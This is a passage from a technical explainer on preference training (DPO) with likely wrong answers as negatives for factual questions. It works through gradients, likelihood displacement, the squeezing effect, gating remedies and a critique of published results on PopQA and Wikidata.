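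Liu and colleagues measure the correct answer's place on the list separately from its probability. Their mean reciprocal rank averages one divided by that place, so first place counts as 1, third as 0.33 and 29th as 0.034. They also average the probability of the correct answer over the questions where it is on the list. Next-token training alone raised Qwen3-4B's mean reciprocal rank on the Wikidata questions from 0.31 to 0.46, while the average probability fell from 4.4% to 2.6%. Some of that fall may come from correct answers that newly entered the list with low probabilities.

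The difference also affects which negatives a developer gets. Liu and colleagues describe two ways to cut the list, by a probability threshold or by a fixed number of answers, such as five or ten. In their experiments, they drew five from a shared pool. The examples below show how each rule would handle three kinds of question, with an assumed threshold of 0.10.

| Question | Probabilities of the wrong answers | Five most probable | Threshold of 0.10 |
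|---|---|---|---|
| One dominant error | 0.90, then all below 0.01 | One likely error and four the model rarely makes | One |
| The film director | 0.24, 0.225, 0.12, then all below 0.08 | Three likely errors and two weaker ones | Three |
| An unknown birthday | About 0.003 each | Five nearly arbitrary dates | None |

Using a fixed number of pairs per question gives every question the same weight in training, but many of the pairs may be useless. With a threshold, the number of pairs depends on how many likely errors there are. A threshold of 0.10 can never select more than ten answers, because the probabilities can't add up to more than one. That threshold selects no answers to the birthday question, although the model almost always gets it wrong. It also tends to exclude long names, so the same threshold is stricter for company names than for colours.

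### When the likely text is the preferred text

Choi, Chae and colleagues (2024) present a method called MPO in *Model-based Preference Optimization in Abstractive Summarization without Human Feedback*. It uses DPO to make summaries more faithful to the source text. Beam search provides the preferred summary and random sampling provides the rejected one, which seems odd if beam search is good at finding falsehoods. No person or automatic metric checks which summary is better.

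Choi and colleagues trained three models with 6 to 7 billion parameters on Reddit posts and BBC articles. They measured faithfulness with AlignScore, an automatic score for how well the source supports a summary, reported here out of 100. On the Reddit posts, MPO raised GPT-J's score from 89.2 to 91.6, Mistral-7B's from 87.9 to 92.1 and LLaMA2-7B's from 84.9 to 85.3. A version of GPT-J trained on human preferences scored 88.1. People who compared 100 pairs of summaries from these two versions of GPT-J chose MPO's 51% of the time, so the gain in faithfulness didn't make the summaries clearly better overall.

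The rejected summaries were much worse to begin with. Before MPO, GPT-J's beam search summaries scored about 89 and its ordinary random samples scored 58. Choi and colleagues generated the rejected summaries by raising the temperature, which makes unlikely tokens more common, until the score fell to 25. Much of that text had little to do with the source. These negatives are very different from "Paris" in the Marrant example, an answer the model would readily give.

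When the prompt includes the source, likely text tends to be faithful because the model can copy from it. If the prompt includes a short biography stating that Ilse Marrant was born in Ghent, the probability of "Ghent" might rise from 0.09 to 0.97. Beam search would then rank "Ghent" first, and random sampling would rarely produce "Paris". Without the biography, the model has only what it learned in training, and its most probable answer is "Paris".

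Experiments on other tasks with a source show the same pattern. In *On Hallucination and Predictive Uncertainty in Conditional Language Generation*, Xiao and Wang (2021) had a model describe Wikipedia tables in sentences. They compared the 5% of sentences with the lowest average uncertainty per token to the 5% with the highest. The tables supported 99.0% of the sentences in the first group and 41.3% in the second.

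Probability still tracks truth when a model answers from memory. Fadeeva and colleagues tested how well a model's uncertainty separates good answers from bad ones, on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. With beam search, Gemma 3 4B scored 0.77 and 0.72 on two sets of questions it answered from memory, and 0.60 and 0.61 on two sets that came with a source. The sets differ in other ways, but even without a source, a model's top answer is clearly more trustworthy when the alternatives agree with it.

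MPO and the beam search method differ mainly in whether they have a correct answer to work from. MPO has no correct summary to compare with, so it treats the likely text as better. That would work poorly for obscure facts. Qwen3-4B's first answer was wrong on 87% of the PopQA questions, so preferring it would reinforce a falsehood in most of the pairs. Liu and colleagues already have the correct answer from the triple, so they use probability only to find errors.

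MPO's reliance on likely text also encourages copying. When Choi and colleagues repeated the training for three rounds, the summaries copied more and more of the source. Copying helps keep a summary faithful, but it is a poor way to summarise.

Later work on summarisation compares more similar summaries or introduces errors more deliberately. *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics* (2026) pairs the two most probable beam search summaries, so that they differ very little, and learns preferences from several automatic metrics. *TrueBrief* (2026) uses artificial summaries with hallucinations as the rejected examples, and explores giving the model several of them for each good summary.

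Training on pairs of similar answers can be risky, however. Choi and colleagues used GPT-J's greedy summary as the rejected text and its beam search summary as the preferred one. AlignScore fell from 89.2 to 52.0, and word overlap with human-written summaries fell from 26.7 to 0.9 on a scale of 100. They suspect that the two summaries were too similar for the model to learn a useful difference. Short factual answers such as Ghent and Paris usually have less in common, but Steven Spielberg and Steven Soderbergh share a first token, and training would raise that token's probability in the preferred answer while lowering it in the rejected one.

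## What preference training does to a likely wrong answer

Once beam search has supplied a pair, such as Ghent as the preferred answer and Paris as the rejected one, DPO controls only the ratio between their probabilities. That ratio can improve even as Ghent becomes less likely, and the probability taken from Paris can go to a third answer, such as Brussels.

### The loss and its gradient

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derived DPO as a shortcut for a longer procedure in which developers first train a separate model to predict which answers people prefer and give each answer a score, called a reward. They then train the language model to earn a high reward without moving far from where it started. The best possible result of this trade-off multiplies the starting probability of each answer by e^(reward/β) and rescales so that the probabilities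 add up to one. β is a positive number that sets the penalty for moving away from the start.

Read backwards, the formula gives the reward of an answer from the change in its probability, apart from a constant that is the same for every answer to the question. The constant cancels when two answers are compared, so a developer can skip the reward model and train on pairs directly. For one pair:

gap = ln[P(truth) / P_ref(truth)] − ln[P(negative) / P_ref(negative)]

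loss = −ln σ(β × gap), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^−t)

P is the probability under the model being trained, and P_ref is the probability under the reference model, a frozen copy of the starting model. At first the two models are identical, so the gap is 0 and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. As the gap widens, the loss approaches zero.

The gap measures only how much the probabilities have changed since training began. Suppose a model initially gives Paris a probability of 0.60 and Ghent 0.05. If training halves the probability of Paris and doubles that of Ghent, the gap is ln 4, or about 1.4, and the loss has improved, but Paris is still three times as likely as Ghent. The two become equally likely only when the gap reaches about 2.5. In the worst case from the Marrant table, where Paris starts at 0.41 and Ghent at 0.000001, the gap must reach about 12.9.

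The gradient shows how each pair changes the model:

gradient of loss = −β × σ(−β × gap) × [gradient of ln P(truth) − gradient of ln P(negative)]

Training moves the parameters against this gradient, which pushes the probability of the true answer up and that of the negative down. The factor σ(−β × gap) is 0.5 at the start and shrinks towards zero as the gap grows, so pairs the model has already separated have little further influence. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this factor could make the model's text degenerate.

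β also determines how soon the push fades. It falls to a tenth of its initial strength when β times the gap reaches about 2.9. With β = 1, the ratio of the truth to the negative has then grown 19-fold. With β = 0.1, a common setting, it has to grow about six-trillion-fold, so training keeps pushing against a falsehood long after the model has practically stopped giving it. A high β has the opposite problem. In the worst Marrant case, with β = 1, the push would have dropped to about a 200,000th of its initial strength by the time Ghent caught up with Paris.

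### One question with four answers

A language model scores each option and converts the scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their sum. To see where the probability goes, suppose that a question has four options: a popular falsehood A, a second falsehood B, the truth, and a single option that stands for the rest. Suppose also that training can change each score independently.

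| | A | B | Truth | Rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| One step against A alone | 0.454 | 0.362 | 0.059 | 0.125 |
| Truth's score up by 1, A's down by 1 | 0.312 | 0.354 | 0.192 | 0.142 |

In the second row, training only pushes against A. A gradient step of size one lowers A's score by one minus its probability, or 0.40, and raises every other score by that option's own probability: 0.25 for B, 0.10 for the rest and 0.05 for the truth. B's score rises most because B was the most likely alternative, and B gains about three quarters of the probability that A loses. The truth becomes slightly more likely but falls further behind B, from a fifth of B's probability to less than a sixth.

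DPO also raises the truth in the same step. The parts of the two gradients that depend on the probabilities cancel, so the scores of B and the rest don't change. The truth does much better, but B now leads, although it wasn't in the pair. If training continues on this pair alone, B takes the lead once the truth's score has risen and the rejected answer's score has fallen by about 0.88 each. The truth overtakes B when both have moved by 1.61. With β = 1, the push has dropped to a thirteenth of its initial strength by then, so training could easily stop while the model is giving a new wrong answer.

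This is the argument for several negatives per question, though the example makes it look weaker than one might expect. Compare two ways of spending two units of training:

| | A | B | Truth | Rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two units on truth over A | 0.101 | 0.312 | 0.461 | 0.125 |
| One unit on truth over A, one on truth over B | 0.282 | 0.118 | 0.472 | 0.128 |

The true answer ends up at almost the same probability with or without the second negative, because most of its gain comes from the rise in its own score. The second negative mainly lowers B's probability, which widens the true answer's lead over it. This matters more when β is high, because the gradient from the pair with A then becomes small before the true answer has overtaken B, while a pair with B would still have a substantial gradient.

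In this simple model, each preference pair raises the correct answer's score, lowers the negative's, and leaves all other scores unchanged. The correct answer's probability must therefore rise, however many negatives there are.

### How the truth can become less likely

The DPO loss doesn't guarantee this. Suppose training cut the probability of the truth from 0.05 to 0.005 and that of A from 0.60 to 0.006. The gap would be 2.3, compared with 2 in the step that raised the truth to 0.192. The loss would therefore be slightly lower than in that step, even though almost 99% of the probability would now be on other answers.

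Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call it likelihood displacement when the loss improves but the average log probability of the preferred answers falls. They produced it in a very simple setup, in which three models agreed or disagreed with statements in a single token. They first trained each model on the preferred tokens, then ran DPO on one prompt at a time. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 at its lowest, averaged over ten runs, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most.

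This can happen even with a single prompt and single-token answers, although it can't in the four-answer example, because a real network doesn't score each token independently. It summarises the text so far as a list of numbers, the hidden state, and each token has an output vector of the same length. A token's score is the dot product of its output vector and the hidden state, so a change to the hidden state moves every score at once.

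In this example, each option has a vector of two numbers: (1, 0) for the truth, (1, −1) for A, (0, 1) for B and (0, 0) for the rest. A fixed offset in each score gives the same starting probabilities as before, and training changes only the hidden state. Preferring the truth to A moves the hidden state in the direction of the truth's vector minus A's, which is (0, 1) because their first numbers are equal and cancel. Moving the hidden state by (0, 1) leaves the truth's score unchanged, lowers A's by 1 and raises B's by 1. The new probabilities are 0.210 for A, 0.647 for B, 0.048 for the truth and 0.095 for the rest. The truth's score has risen by 1 relative to A's, but the truth is less likely than before.

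Actual training also adjusts the output vectors, which raises the true answer's score directly, so a slight resemblance between the true answer and the negative isn't enough to cause displacement. Razin and colleagues prove that, for single-token answers, the true answer gains less probability, or loses more, the more its vector points in the same direction as the negative's and the more the other likely tokens align with the difference between the two. This may explain why "Yes" became more likely. "No" and "Never" share much of their meaning, so subtracting one vector from the other cancels what they share and may leave a direction that has little to do with denial.

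Some displacement is harmless because the probability moves to another form of the same answer. Training Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No" lowered the probability of "Yes" from 0.99 to 0.03, but variants such as "yes" gained the most probability. For a factual question, a shift from "Ghent" to "Gent" would count as displacement without making the model less accurate. Researchers who track only one spelling of the correct answer can therefore overestimate the damage.

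*Gradient-Gated DPO* (Mouiche and Bahi, 2026) gives a more general condition. For a small training step, the truth loses probability if the dot product of the two gradients in the DPO formula is larger than the squared length of the truth's own gradient. This happens when the parameters that raise the truth overlap so much with those that raise the negative that the push against the negative lowers the truth more than the pull toward the truth raises it. *DPO-Shift* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) measured the dot product on ordinary chat data with Llama 3-8B and found it positive for 71.4% of pairs. In those pairs, the push against the negative also lowers the preferred answer, but not necessarily by more than the pull raises it. In the four-answer example with independent scores, the dot product is negative, so the push against A raises the truth's probability.

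Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026) offer another explanation in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*. They show that the DPO loss also follows from a flawed version of the original trade-off, one that penalises changes in probability only for the answers in the training pairs. The best solutions to that version cut the probability of every listed answer, including the preferred one, to at most 37% of its starting value. This result assumes that some unlisted answer has at least as high a reward as the listed ones. That assumption is mild for chat, where a better reply almost always exists, but less natural for a question with one correct answer. Even then, nothing in the loss prevents the model from assigning such a reward to an unlisted falsehood. Their remedy, SquaredPO, replaces the penalty so that β effectively increases for an answer whose probability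 is falling.

### Answers of several tokens

The four-answer example also treats each answer as a single choice, while a model chooses one token at a time. In the film question, the true answer is Maria Lind and the negative is Steven Spielberg. At the first token, the model has seen only the question in both cases, so DPO raises "Maria" and lowers "Steven". At the second token, the contexts differ. After "Steven", training lowers "Spielberg" but has no true surname to raise. If the scores are independent and the other surnames count as one option, a step of size one lowers "Spielberg" from 0.60 to 0.44 and raises "Soderbergh", another wrong answer, from 0.30 to 0.44.

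If the correct answer were Steven Soderbergh, the upward and downward effects of training on the probability of "Steven" would cancel exactly, and only the surnames would contribute to the update. Shared endings cause more trouble. If "Ghent, Belgium" is preferred to "Bruges, Belgium", training raises the probability of "Belgium" after "Ghent" and lowers it after "Bruges". The model's hidden states at those two points are probably similar, so the decrease partly undoes the increase. It's safer to write both answers without the country.

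### The squeezing effect

Training against an answer that is already unlikely can shift probability from the other answers to the most likely one, even when that one is wrong. Suppose that "Tokyo" is part of the rest in the four-answer example, with a probability of 0.001, and that training takes one step against it alone. Tokyo's score falls by almost 1, while A's score rises by 0.60, B's by 0.25 and the truth's by only 0.05. As a result, A's probability rises from 0.60 to 0.69 and the truth's falls from 0.05 to 0.033. Tokyo lost less than 0.001, so nearly all of A's gain came from the other answers.

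Ren and Sutherland (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, named this the squeezing effect. They prove that, in a simple softmax model, training against an answer lowers its probability and raises the probability of the most likely answer among the others. They also describe two less strict tendencies. The other answers lose more probability when the distribution is already more concentrated on one answer, and the effect is worse when the negative example is unlikely.

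They then looked for the squeezing effect in language models with 0.4 to 2.8 billion parameters, which they trained on 5,000 pairs of chat replies. During DPO, they tracked the preferred and rejected replies, paraphrases of both, replies to other prompts and random text. All of these became less likely. To find where the probability had gone, they recorded the log probability of the model's top-ranked token at every position in each preferred reply. The total rose from −113 to −63 over eight passes through the data. This fits the effect, since the gains went to tokens the model already favoured.

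Huo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SPS*, argue that the same effect limits reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, where training also pushes against wrong solutions. Their evidence is less direct. More training didn't steadily increase the number of problems a model solved at least once in 128 attempts, but this result could have other causes.

It's useful here to distinguish squeezing, which concerns which answer gains probability, from likelihood displacement, which concerns whether the correct answer loses it. Some researchers treat them as the same thing. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) does so, and proposes a change to the optimiser as a remedy for both. The correct answer lost probability in the vector example because it resembled a very likely negative, and in the Tokyo example because the negative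 was unlikely.

The squeezing effect is probably weaker for short factual answers than for chat. Ren and Sutherland point out that the upward push on the preferred answer cancels the effect where the two contexts are identical. Two chat replies usually diverge within a few words and then continue for dozens of tokens in different contexts. With "Ghent" and "Paris", the first token mostly determines the answer, and its context is the same for both. If the Tokyo step also raises the truth's score by 1, the truth rises to 0.125 and A drops slightly to 0.55, so the pair is an inefficient way to lower A but does no harm.

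### Likely negatives that resemble the truth

Beam search picks good negatives as far as squeezing is concerned, because they still have plenty of probability to lose. Ren and Sutherland obtained likely negatives by training the model on the rejected replies as well as the preferred ones before DPO. After four rounds of DPO, ChatGPT judged this model's replies better than those of the ordinarily trained model 69% of the time, and Claude did so 60% of the time. Applied to facts, their method would mean first teaching the model to say that Marrant was born in Tokyo, a step that beam search makes unnecessary.

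This advantage doesn't last through training, because successful training makes the negative unlikely, and with a low β, training keeps lowering its probability even then. The advantage is also smaller when negatives come from a shared pool, because the popular birthplaces in the pool may be improbable for a particular painter.

Similarity is the bigger worry, because the wrong answers near the top of the list are usually of the same type as the correct one, such as other cities for a birthplace. Brussels and Ghent are both Belgian cities and appear in similar sentences, so a network may well represent them in similar ways. Training that lowers the probability of Brussels could then lower the probability of Ghent too. By the same reasoning as for "No" and "Never", cities outside Belgium might even become more likely.

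Displacement can happen even when the negatives are likely, as an experiment on safety training shows. Razin and colleagues tried to train two chat models to refuse more unsafe requests. They had each model write two replies to every request, so the training pairs were on-policy, and marked refusals as preferred over compliance. The models already refused most requests, so over 70% of the pairs contained two refusals, and for these a scoring model chose the better one. After DPO, Llama-3-8B-Instruct refused only 33.4% of the requests in the training set, down from 74.4%, and Gemma-2B-IT refused 54.8%, down from 80.5%.

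To find out which pairs were responsible, the researchers derived a measure of similarity that they call the CHES score, for centred hidden embedding similarity. For each answer, it adds up the hidden states from which the model predicts the answer's tokens:

CHES = (sum for the preferred answer) · (sum for the negative) − ‖sum for the preferred answer‖²

A higher score means the two answers are more alike to the model. The researchers trained models on groups of 512 chat pairs with different scores. Preferred answers lost more probability in groups with higher scores, and became more likely in the lowest-scoring groups. The number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other didn't predict this loss. Pairs in which the negative was longer than the preferred answer tended to have high scores. This is mildly reassuring for beam search, which favours short answers.

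But the CHES score cannot distinguish between negatives when the preferred and negative answers are both single tokens. The model predicts both from the same hidden state, the one after the question, so the two sums are identical and the score is always zero, whether the negative is Brussels or Tokyo. Including the marker that ends the answer would add a second hidden state and make the scores differ. According to the theory, the output vectors are what matter for single tokens, and a developer could compare those directly.

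Neither Ren and Sutherland nor Razin and colleagues tested questions about facts like birthplaces, so it's unclear how the benefit of likely negatives compares with the harm from similar ones. For short answers, the harm seems more important, because the shared context at the first token already gives some protection against squeezing but none against overlapping output vectors.

Displacement can also come from other questions. Razin and colleagues show that a preferred answer loses more probability if it is also the negative for other questions in the data. This would happen to Paris if some of the painters were born there, since it would be the preferred answer for those painters and a negative for others.

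### Adding a likelihood term

The most direct remedy is to reward the probability of the truth itself:

total loss = DPO loss + λ × [−ln P(truth)]

λ sets the weight of the likelihood term. Compare the two results that DPO rated almost equally, with λ = 1 and β = 0.1. When the truth rises to 0.192, the DPO loss is 0.60 and the likelihood term 1.65, for a total of 2.25. When it falls to 0.005, the DPO loss is 0.58 and the likelihood term 5.30, for a total of 5.88. The combined loss clearly prefers the first result.

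The likelihood term also lowers the scores of wrong answers without needing a list of them. In the four-answer example, a step of size one on this term alone raises the truth's score by 0.95 and lowers each other answer's score by that answer's probability, so A's score falls most. The truth's probability rises to 0.174, A's falls to 0.443 and B's rises slightly to 0.262. The DPO step raised the truth a little more, to 0.192, and lowered A much more, to 0.312. This suggests that DPO mainly contributes by further lowering the negatives it names, while ordinary training can produce much of the increase in the truth's probability.

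The likelihood term's effect, unlike that of the DPO term, doesn't depend on the gap. It weakens only as the probability of the correct answer approaches one, so it still helps when β is high and the correct answer started out much less likely than the wrong one.

When Ren and Sutherland trained models on preferred replies alone, the reply to one prompt also became more likely as a reply to other prompts. They suggest this is one way fine-tuning causes hallucinations. For example, a model that learns that Marrant was born in Ghent might become more likely to say that other painters were born there too.

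### Filtering and gating

In the refusal experiment, filtering and the likelihood term both prevented the fall in refusals, but filtering raised the refusal rate more. Razin and colleagues kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores and ran ordinary DPO on them. These pairs tended to contain one refusal and one harmful reply, which shows the preferred behavior much more clearly than a pair of refusals does.

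Copying this filter for facts would be a mistake. Refusing is a general habit that a model can learn from a few clear examples. The researchers could preserve it with only 5% of their pairs, and the refusal rate fell again when they kept more than 15%. Discarding 85% or more of the pairs in a collection of facts could leave most of the facts untaught. A developer could instead drop the negatives that most resemble the truth and keep at least one pair, or the likelihood term alone, for every question. But the negative most similar to the truth may also be the wrong answer the model gives most often.

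DPO-Shift instead keeps all the pairs but weakens the push against the negative by multiplying its part of the gap by a number below one. A smaller number leaves the preferred answer more likely but separates the two answers less. Every pair gets the same number at any point in training, so the push weakens as much against a dominant falsehood as against one that has already become negligible.

Gate-DPO, the method that Mouiche and Bahi propose, adjusts the push for each pair according to how likely the negative currently is. It multiplies the negative's part of the gap by

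g = σ(α × [s − τ])

Here s is the geometric mean of the probabilities of the negative's tokens, τ is the value of s at which the gate is half open, and α controls how sharply the gate closes. With the paper's settings of τ = 0.10 and α = 50, a single-token falsehood with a probability of 0.38 gets almost the full push. At 0.08 it gets 27%, and at 0.02 about 2%. Weakening the push also makes the gap grow more slowly, so the pull on the truth lasts longer. A second version sets s to the 10th percentile of the token probabilities, to detect a few very unlikely tokens in a long reply, and lowers τ to 0.005. With those settings, the gate always lets through at least about 44% of the push.

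The researchers tested the method on chat replies. The table gives the average change in log probability after training Pythia-410M, a small open model.

| Method | Preferred replies | Rejected replies | Gap | Unrelated text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | −11.90 | −26.35 | 14.45 | −27.55 |
| Gate-DPO, geometric mean | +1.17 | −7.31 | 8.48 | −1.42 |
| Gate-DPO, 10th percentile | +1.30 | −7.60 | 8.90 | −3.86 |

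DPO achieved the widest gap but made the preferred replies about 150,000 times less likely. The gate produced a smaller gap but made the preferred replies more likely. It also made them more likely in all eight combinations of four models and two datasets. The size of the benefit is uncertain, because a separate run with the same model and the same amount of training gave −4.84 for DPO and +3.50 for the first gate. Displacement also varied widely between models. In LLaMA-7B, ordinary DPO left the preferred replies almost unchanged on one dataset and made them more likely on the other.

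There is little evidence that the gate improves the text itself. AI judges preferred the gated models' replies in 52 to 69% of comparisons, but these used only 30 prompts. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2025) provides better support for the general idea. It uses a similar weight to reduce the push against unlikely negatives in models that handle images. Together with a gentler first stage of training, this weight raised accuracy on MMMU, a collection of university-level questions with images, to 74.6%, compared with 71.1% for DPO.

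Gating looks well suited to beam search negatives. It would let training make a likely falsehood less probable, then stop once the falsehood had become rare. With a shared pool, it would also remove most of the pressure against popular answers that the model is unlikely to give to the question at hand. In LLaMA-7B, however, the second gate left the rejected replies slightly more likely than before training, because raising the probability of the preferred reply raised theirs too. That may be acceptable when the rejected reply is a slightly worse chat reply, but not when it is a falsehood.

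The geometric mean is also a bad measure for names. Suppose a false name has four tokens. The first has a probability of 0.001, and the others have 0.95 each because the rest of the name is easy to predict from the first token. The model would give this answer less than once in a thousand attempts, yet the geometric mean is 0.17 and the gate stays 97% open. For factual answers, basing the gate on the probability of the whole name would make more sense.

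## The published test of the method

Liu and colleagues used a less resource-intensive variant of the method they describe, and they seem to have tested the trained models on the same facts that were in the training data. The reported gains are large, but these two choices make it hard to tell how much the negative examples contributed and whether the models recall facts outside that data.

### One pool for each type of question

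The variant that takes less compute uses a shared pool. Each question gets five random negatives from the model's 20 top answers for its type, such as "Who was the director of …?". The negatives are much less specific as a result. The version of PopQA that the researchers used has 12,518 questions of 15 types, so the pools hold at most 300 different wrong answers for all of them. Each name in the film directors' pool becomes a negative for about a quarter of the 1,784 questions about directors, or 446, including many where the model would never give that name. The random draw also misses good negatives. If Steven Spielberg is in the pool and is also the model's top wrong answer to the question about Maria Lind's film, one draw of five leaves him out 75% of the time. Each question came up three times in training, and even if the researchers made a new draw each time, all three draws would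 miss him 42% of the time.

Liu and colleagues chose the pool for efficiency. They report that 1,000 sampled questions per type are enough to find the answers a model favours, with a cosine similarity of 0.88 and a rank correlation of 0.85. Both compare two sets of answer frequencies and equal 1 when agreement is perfect. The agreement is decent, though answers near 20th place could easily drop in or out. Neither figure measures how often the pool contains the wrong answer that the model prefers for a particular question, which matters more for the method.

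Sampling also saves less work than it appears to. Taking 1,000 questions per type would cut the work on EntityQuestions, the largest collection, from about 175,000 searches to 24,000, but ten of the 15 types in PopQA have fewer than 1,000 questions. The researchers also report each base model's hit ratio, which requires a beam search of width 50 on every question tested. If they tested on the training questions, as seems likely, they already had a separate list for each question and could have used it without running more searches.

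Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a pool also requires questions that fall into meaningful types. Facts taken from ordinary prose wouldn't already be sorted by type.

### Models, questions and training

The researchers trained the base versions of Qwen3 (4, 8 and 14 billion parameters) and Llama 3 (8 billion) with the DPO loss plus the likelihood term. They tried four values of β between 0.05 and 1 and chose 0.1. At that value, the push against a negative example fades very slowly.

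They used three collections of questions, all made by putting the subject of a triple into a fixed template.

| Collection | Questions | Types | Typical relations |
|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA | 12,518 | 15 | Director, author, genre, capital |
| Wikidata set | 16,390 | 6 | Industry, location, material, colour |
| EntityQuestions | 174,797 | 24 | Birthplace, founder, record label |

Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022) introduced PopQA, a set of about 14,000 questions of 16 types, in *When Not to Trust Language Models*. They drew facts at random from Wikidata, a public database, to include many obscure subjects. Liu and colleagues kept only the subjects with a single recorded answer, to avoid teaching the model conflicting facts. Their version has no questions about sports.

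EntityQuestions comes from *Simple Entity-Centric Questions Challenge Dense Retrievers* (Sciavolino, Zhong and colleagues, 2021). Like PopQA, it uses triples from Wikidata, but only ones that a sentence in Wikipedia supports. Training on Wikipedia has therefore probably exposed a model to every fact in EntityQuestions at least once, whereas some of PopQA's facts may exist only as database entries. This makes EntityQuestions the fairer test of whether a method brings out knowledge that a model already has.

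The researchers repeated PopQA three times within a single pass of training and made five pairs per question each time. This produced roughly 188,000 pairs, in which each true answer appeared about 15 times. They repeated EntityQuestions twice, so each true answer appeared about ten times.

### Four measures

Liu and colleagues report four percentages for each model. Accuracy is based on the single answer the model gives when it chooses tokens without randomness. The other three are based on the 50 answers from beam search: the hit ratio, the mean reciprocal rank (counting a missing true answer as zero), and Prob, the average probability of the true answer when it is listed.

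The three Marrant distributions can be treated as three separate questions. Ghent ranks first in one, with a probability of 0.46, ranks third in another, with 0.09, and is absent from the last list. Accuracy is 1/3, or 33%, and the hit ratio is 2/3, or 67%. The mean reciprocal rank is (1 + 1/3 + 0)/3, or 44%. Prob is the average of 0.46 and 0.09, or 27.5%.

Prob leaves out questions with no hit, so it can rise when the model gets worse. If Ghent also fell off the list in the middle case, Prob would jump to 46%. Multiplying Prob by the hit ratio corrects for this by counting missing answers as having zero probability. In the example, the corrected figure would fall from 18% to 15%.

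Some of the accuracies in the paper exceed the mean reciprocal rank, which is always at least the share of questions with the correct answer ranked first. Accuracy therefore can't have been calculated from the beam search list. It may have been marked more loosely. Mallen and colleagues count any answer that contains an accepted answer as correct, so "Ghent, Belgium" would pass for "Ghent". If Liu and colleagues did the same for accuracy but required an exact match in the beam search list, accuracy could come out higher. Comparisons within one measure are unaffected, but anything that combines accuracy with the hit ratio, including some of the estimates below, is approximate.

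### Results on PopQA

To see what each part of the loss contributes, the researchers trained Qwen3-4B with DPO alone, with the likelihood term alone, and with both.

| Qwen3-4B on PopQA | Accuracy | Hit ratio | Mean reciprocal rank | Prob |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 13.05 | 31.60 | 15.17 | 12.38 |
| DPO alone | 9.67 | 18.06 | 11.02 | 33.88 |
| Likelihood term alone | 29.97 | 60.36 | 32.94 | 20.92 |
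| Both | 37.69 | 66.39 | 40.51 | 31.42 |

DPO alone made the model less accurate. It also removed the true answer from the list for at least 13% of the questions, even though the true answer was the preferred one in every pair. Its Prob is high partly because it is averaged over fewer hits. The corrected figure still rose from 3.9% to 6.1%, so the true answer became much more probable on some questions while dropping off the list on others. This fits the concern that DPO rewards a wider gap between the preferred and rejected answers, even when the preferred answer doesn't become more likely.

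The shared pool may be part of the reason. More than half of the PopQA questions ask for a director, producer, author, screenwriter or composer. Ni and colleagues found that the wrong film directors ChatGPT named were mostly different people and mostly obscure. If Qwen3's errors are similar, a pool of 20 names contains few of the wrong answers it would give to any one question, and most of the training lowers the probability of names that were already improbable. The learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, may also have hurt. It was 3 × 10⁻⁵ for every variant, which seems high for preference training. Yang and colleagues used 10⁻⁶ for reinforcement learning on similar questions. DPO alone might have done less damage with a lower learning rate.

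The likelihood term, which is ordinary training on the true answers, produced about 69% of the total gain in accuracy. It raised accuracy by 17 points by itself, and adding DPO raised it by another eight. The share is the same for Qwen3-8B, which went from 16.32% to 38.53% with the likelihood term and to 48.61% with both. The extra gain from DPO is too large to be due to chance in the choice of questions, since the standard error of an accuracy on 12,518 questions is about 0.4 points. The negatives therefore seem to help, but only when combined with the likelihood term.

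DPO hurts alone but helps in combination because the likelihood term keeps the true answer's probability from falling. DPO can then do what it does well, which is to lower the probability of popular answers. Liu and colleagues give the same explanation, and it agrees with the arithmetic for the combined loss. But the experiment doesn't show that the negatives have to be likely ones. The closest it comes to testing this is a comparison with negatives picked by popularity, which did worse.

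The training brought new true answers into the model's top 50, as well as reordering answers already there. For Qwen3-4B, the hit ratio rose by 35 points, so the true answer entered the top 50 for at least a third of the questions. The final accuracy was also higher than the original hit ratio, which is the highest accuracy that reordering alone could have achieved. The difference is much bigger in larger models.

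| PopQA | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Hit ratio before | Hit ratio after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 13.05 | 37.69 | 31.60 | 66.39 |
| Qwen3-8B | 16.32 | 48.61 | 37.06 | 74.92 |
| Qwen3-14B | 19.41 | 63.44 | 41.57 | 84.28 |

For more than a fifth of the questions, Qwen3-14B gave the right answer after training even though that answer had not been among its 50 most likely before. Liu and colleagues think that the method unlocks latent knowledge, and that larger models have more of it. Some of these facts may well have been stored in the model, with the right answers ranked below 50th. But larger models are also better at memorising new facts, which would produce the same pattern. The 14B model started only six points ahead of the 4B model and finished 26 points ahead, which looks more like faster learning than a difference in prior knowledge. Mallen and colleagues found that,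 in older models, size added little knowledge of obscure subjects. On the 4,000 least popular questions in PopQA, GPT-Neo with 6 and 20 billion parameters scored 15% and 16%, and the much larger GPT-3 scored 19%.

The problem the method is meant to fix became more common in the smaller models after training. For Qwen3-4B, the estimated share of questions where a falsehood outranks a true answer on the list grew from 19% to 29%. Many of these true answers weren't on the list before training, so the increase isn't a failure, but training didn't get them to the top.

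### The Wikidata set

DPO alone worked much better on the Wikidata questions.

| Wikidata set | Accuracy | Hit ratio | Mean reciprocal rank | Prob |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B before training | 20.65 | 66.96 | 31.49 | 4.44 |
| DPO alone | 33.84 | 47.46 | 37.54 | 18.42 |
| Likelihood term alone | 37.42 | 79.32 | 45.89 | 2.57 |
| Both | 46.20 | 78.98 | 54.11 | 7.16 |
| Qwen3-8B before training | 23.96 | 70.43 | 34.81 | 5.51 |
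| DPO alone | 38.51 | 49.49 | 41.70 | 51.41 |
| Likelihood term alone | 31.45 | 78.78 | 41.47 | 4.51 |
| Both | 47.58 | 77.10 | 55.98 | 11.10 |

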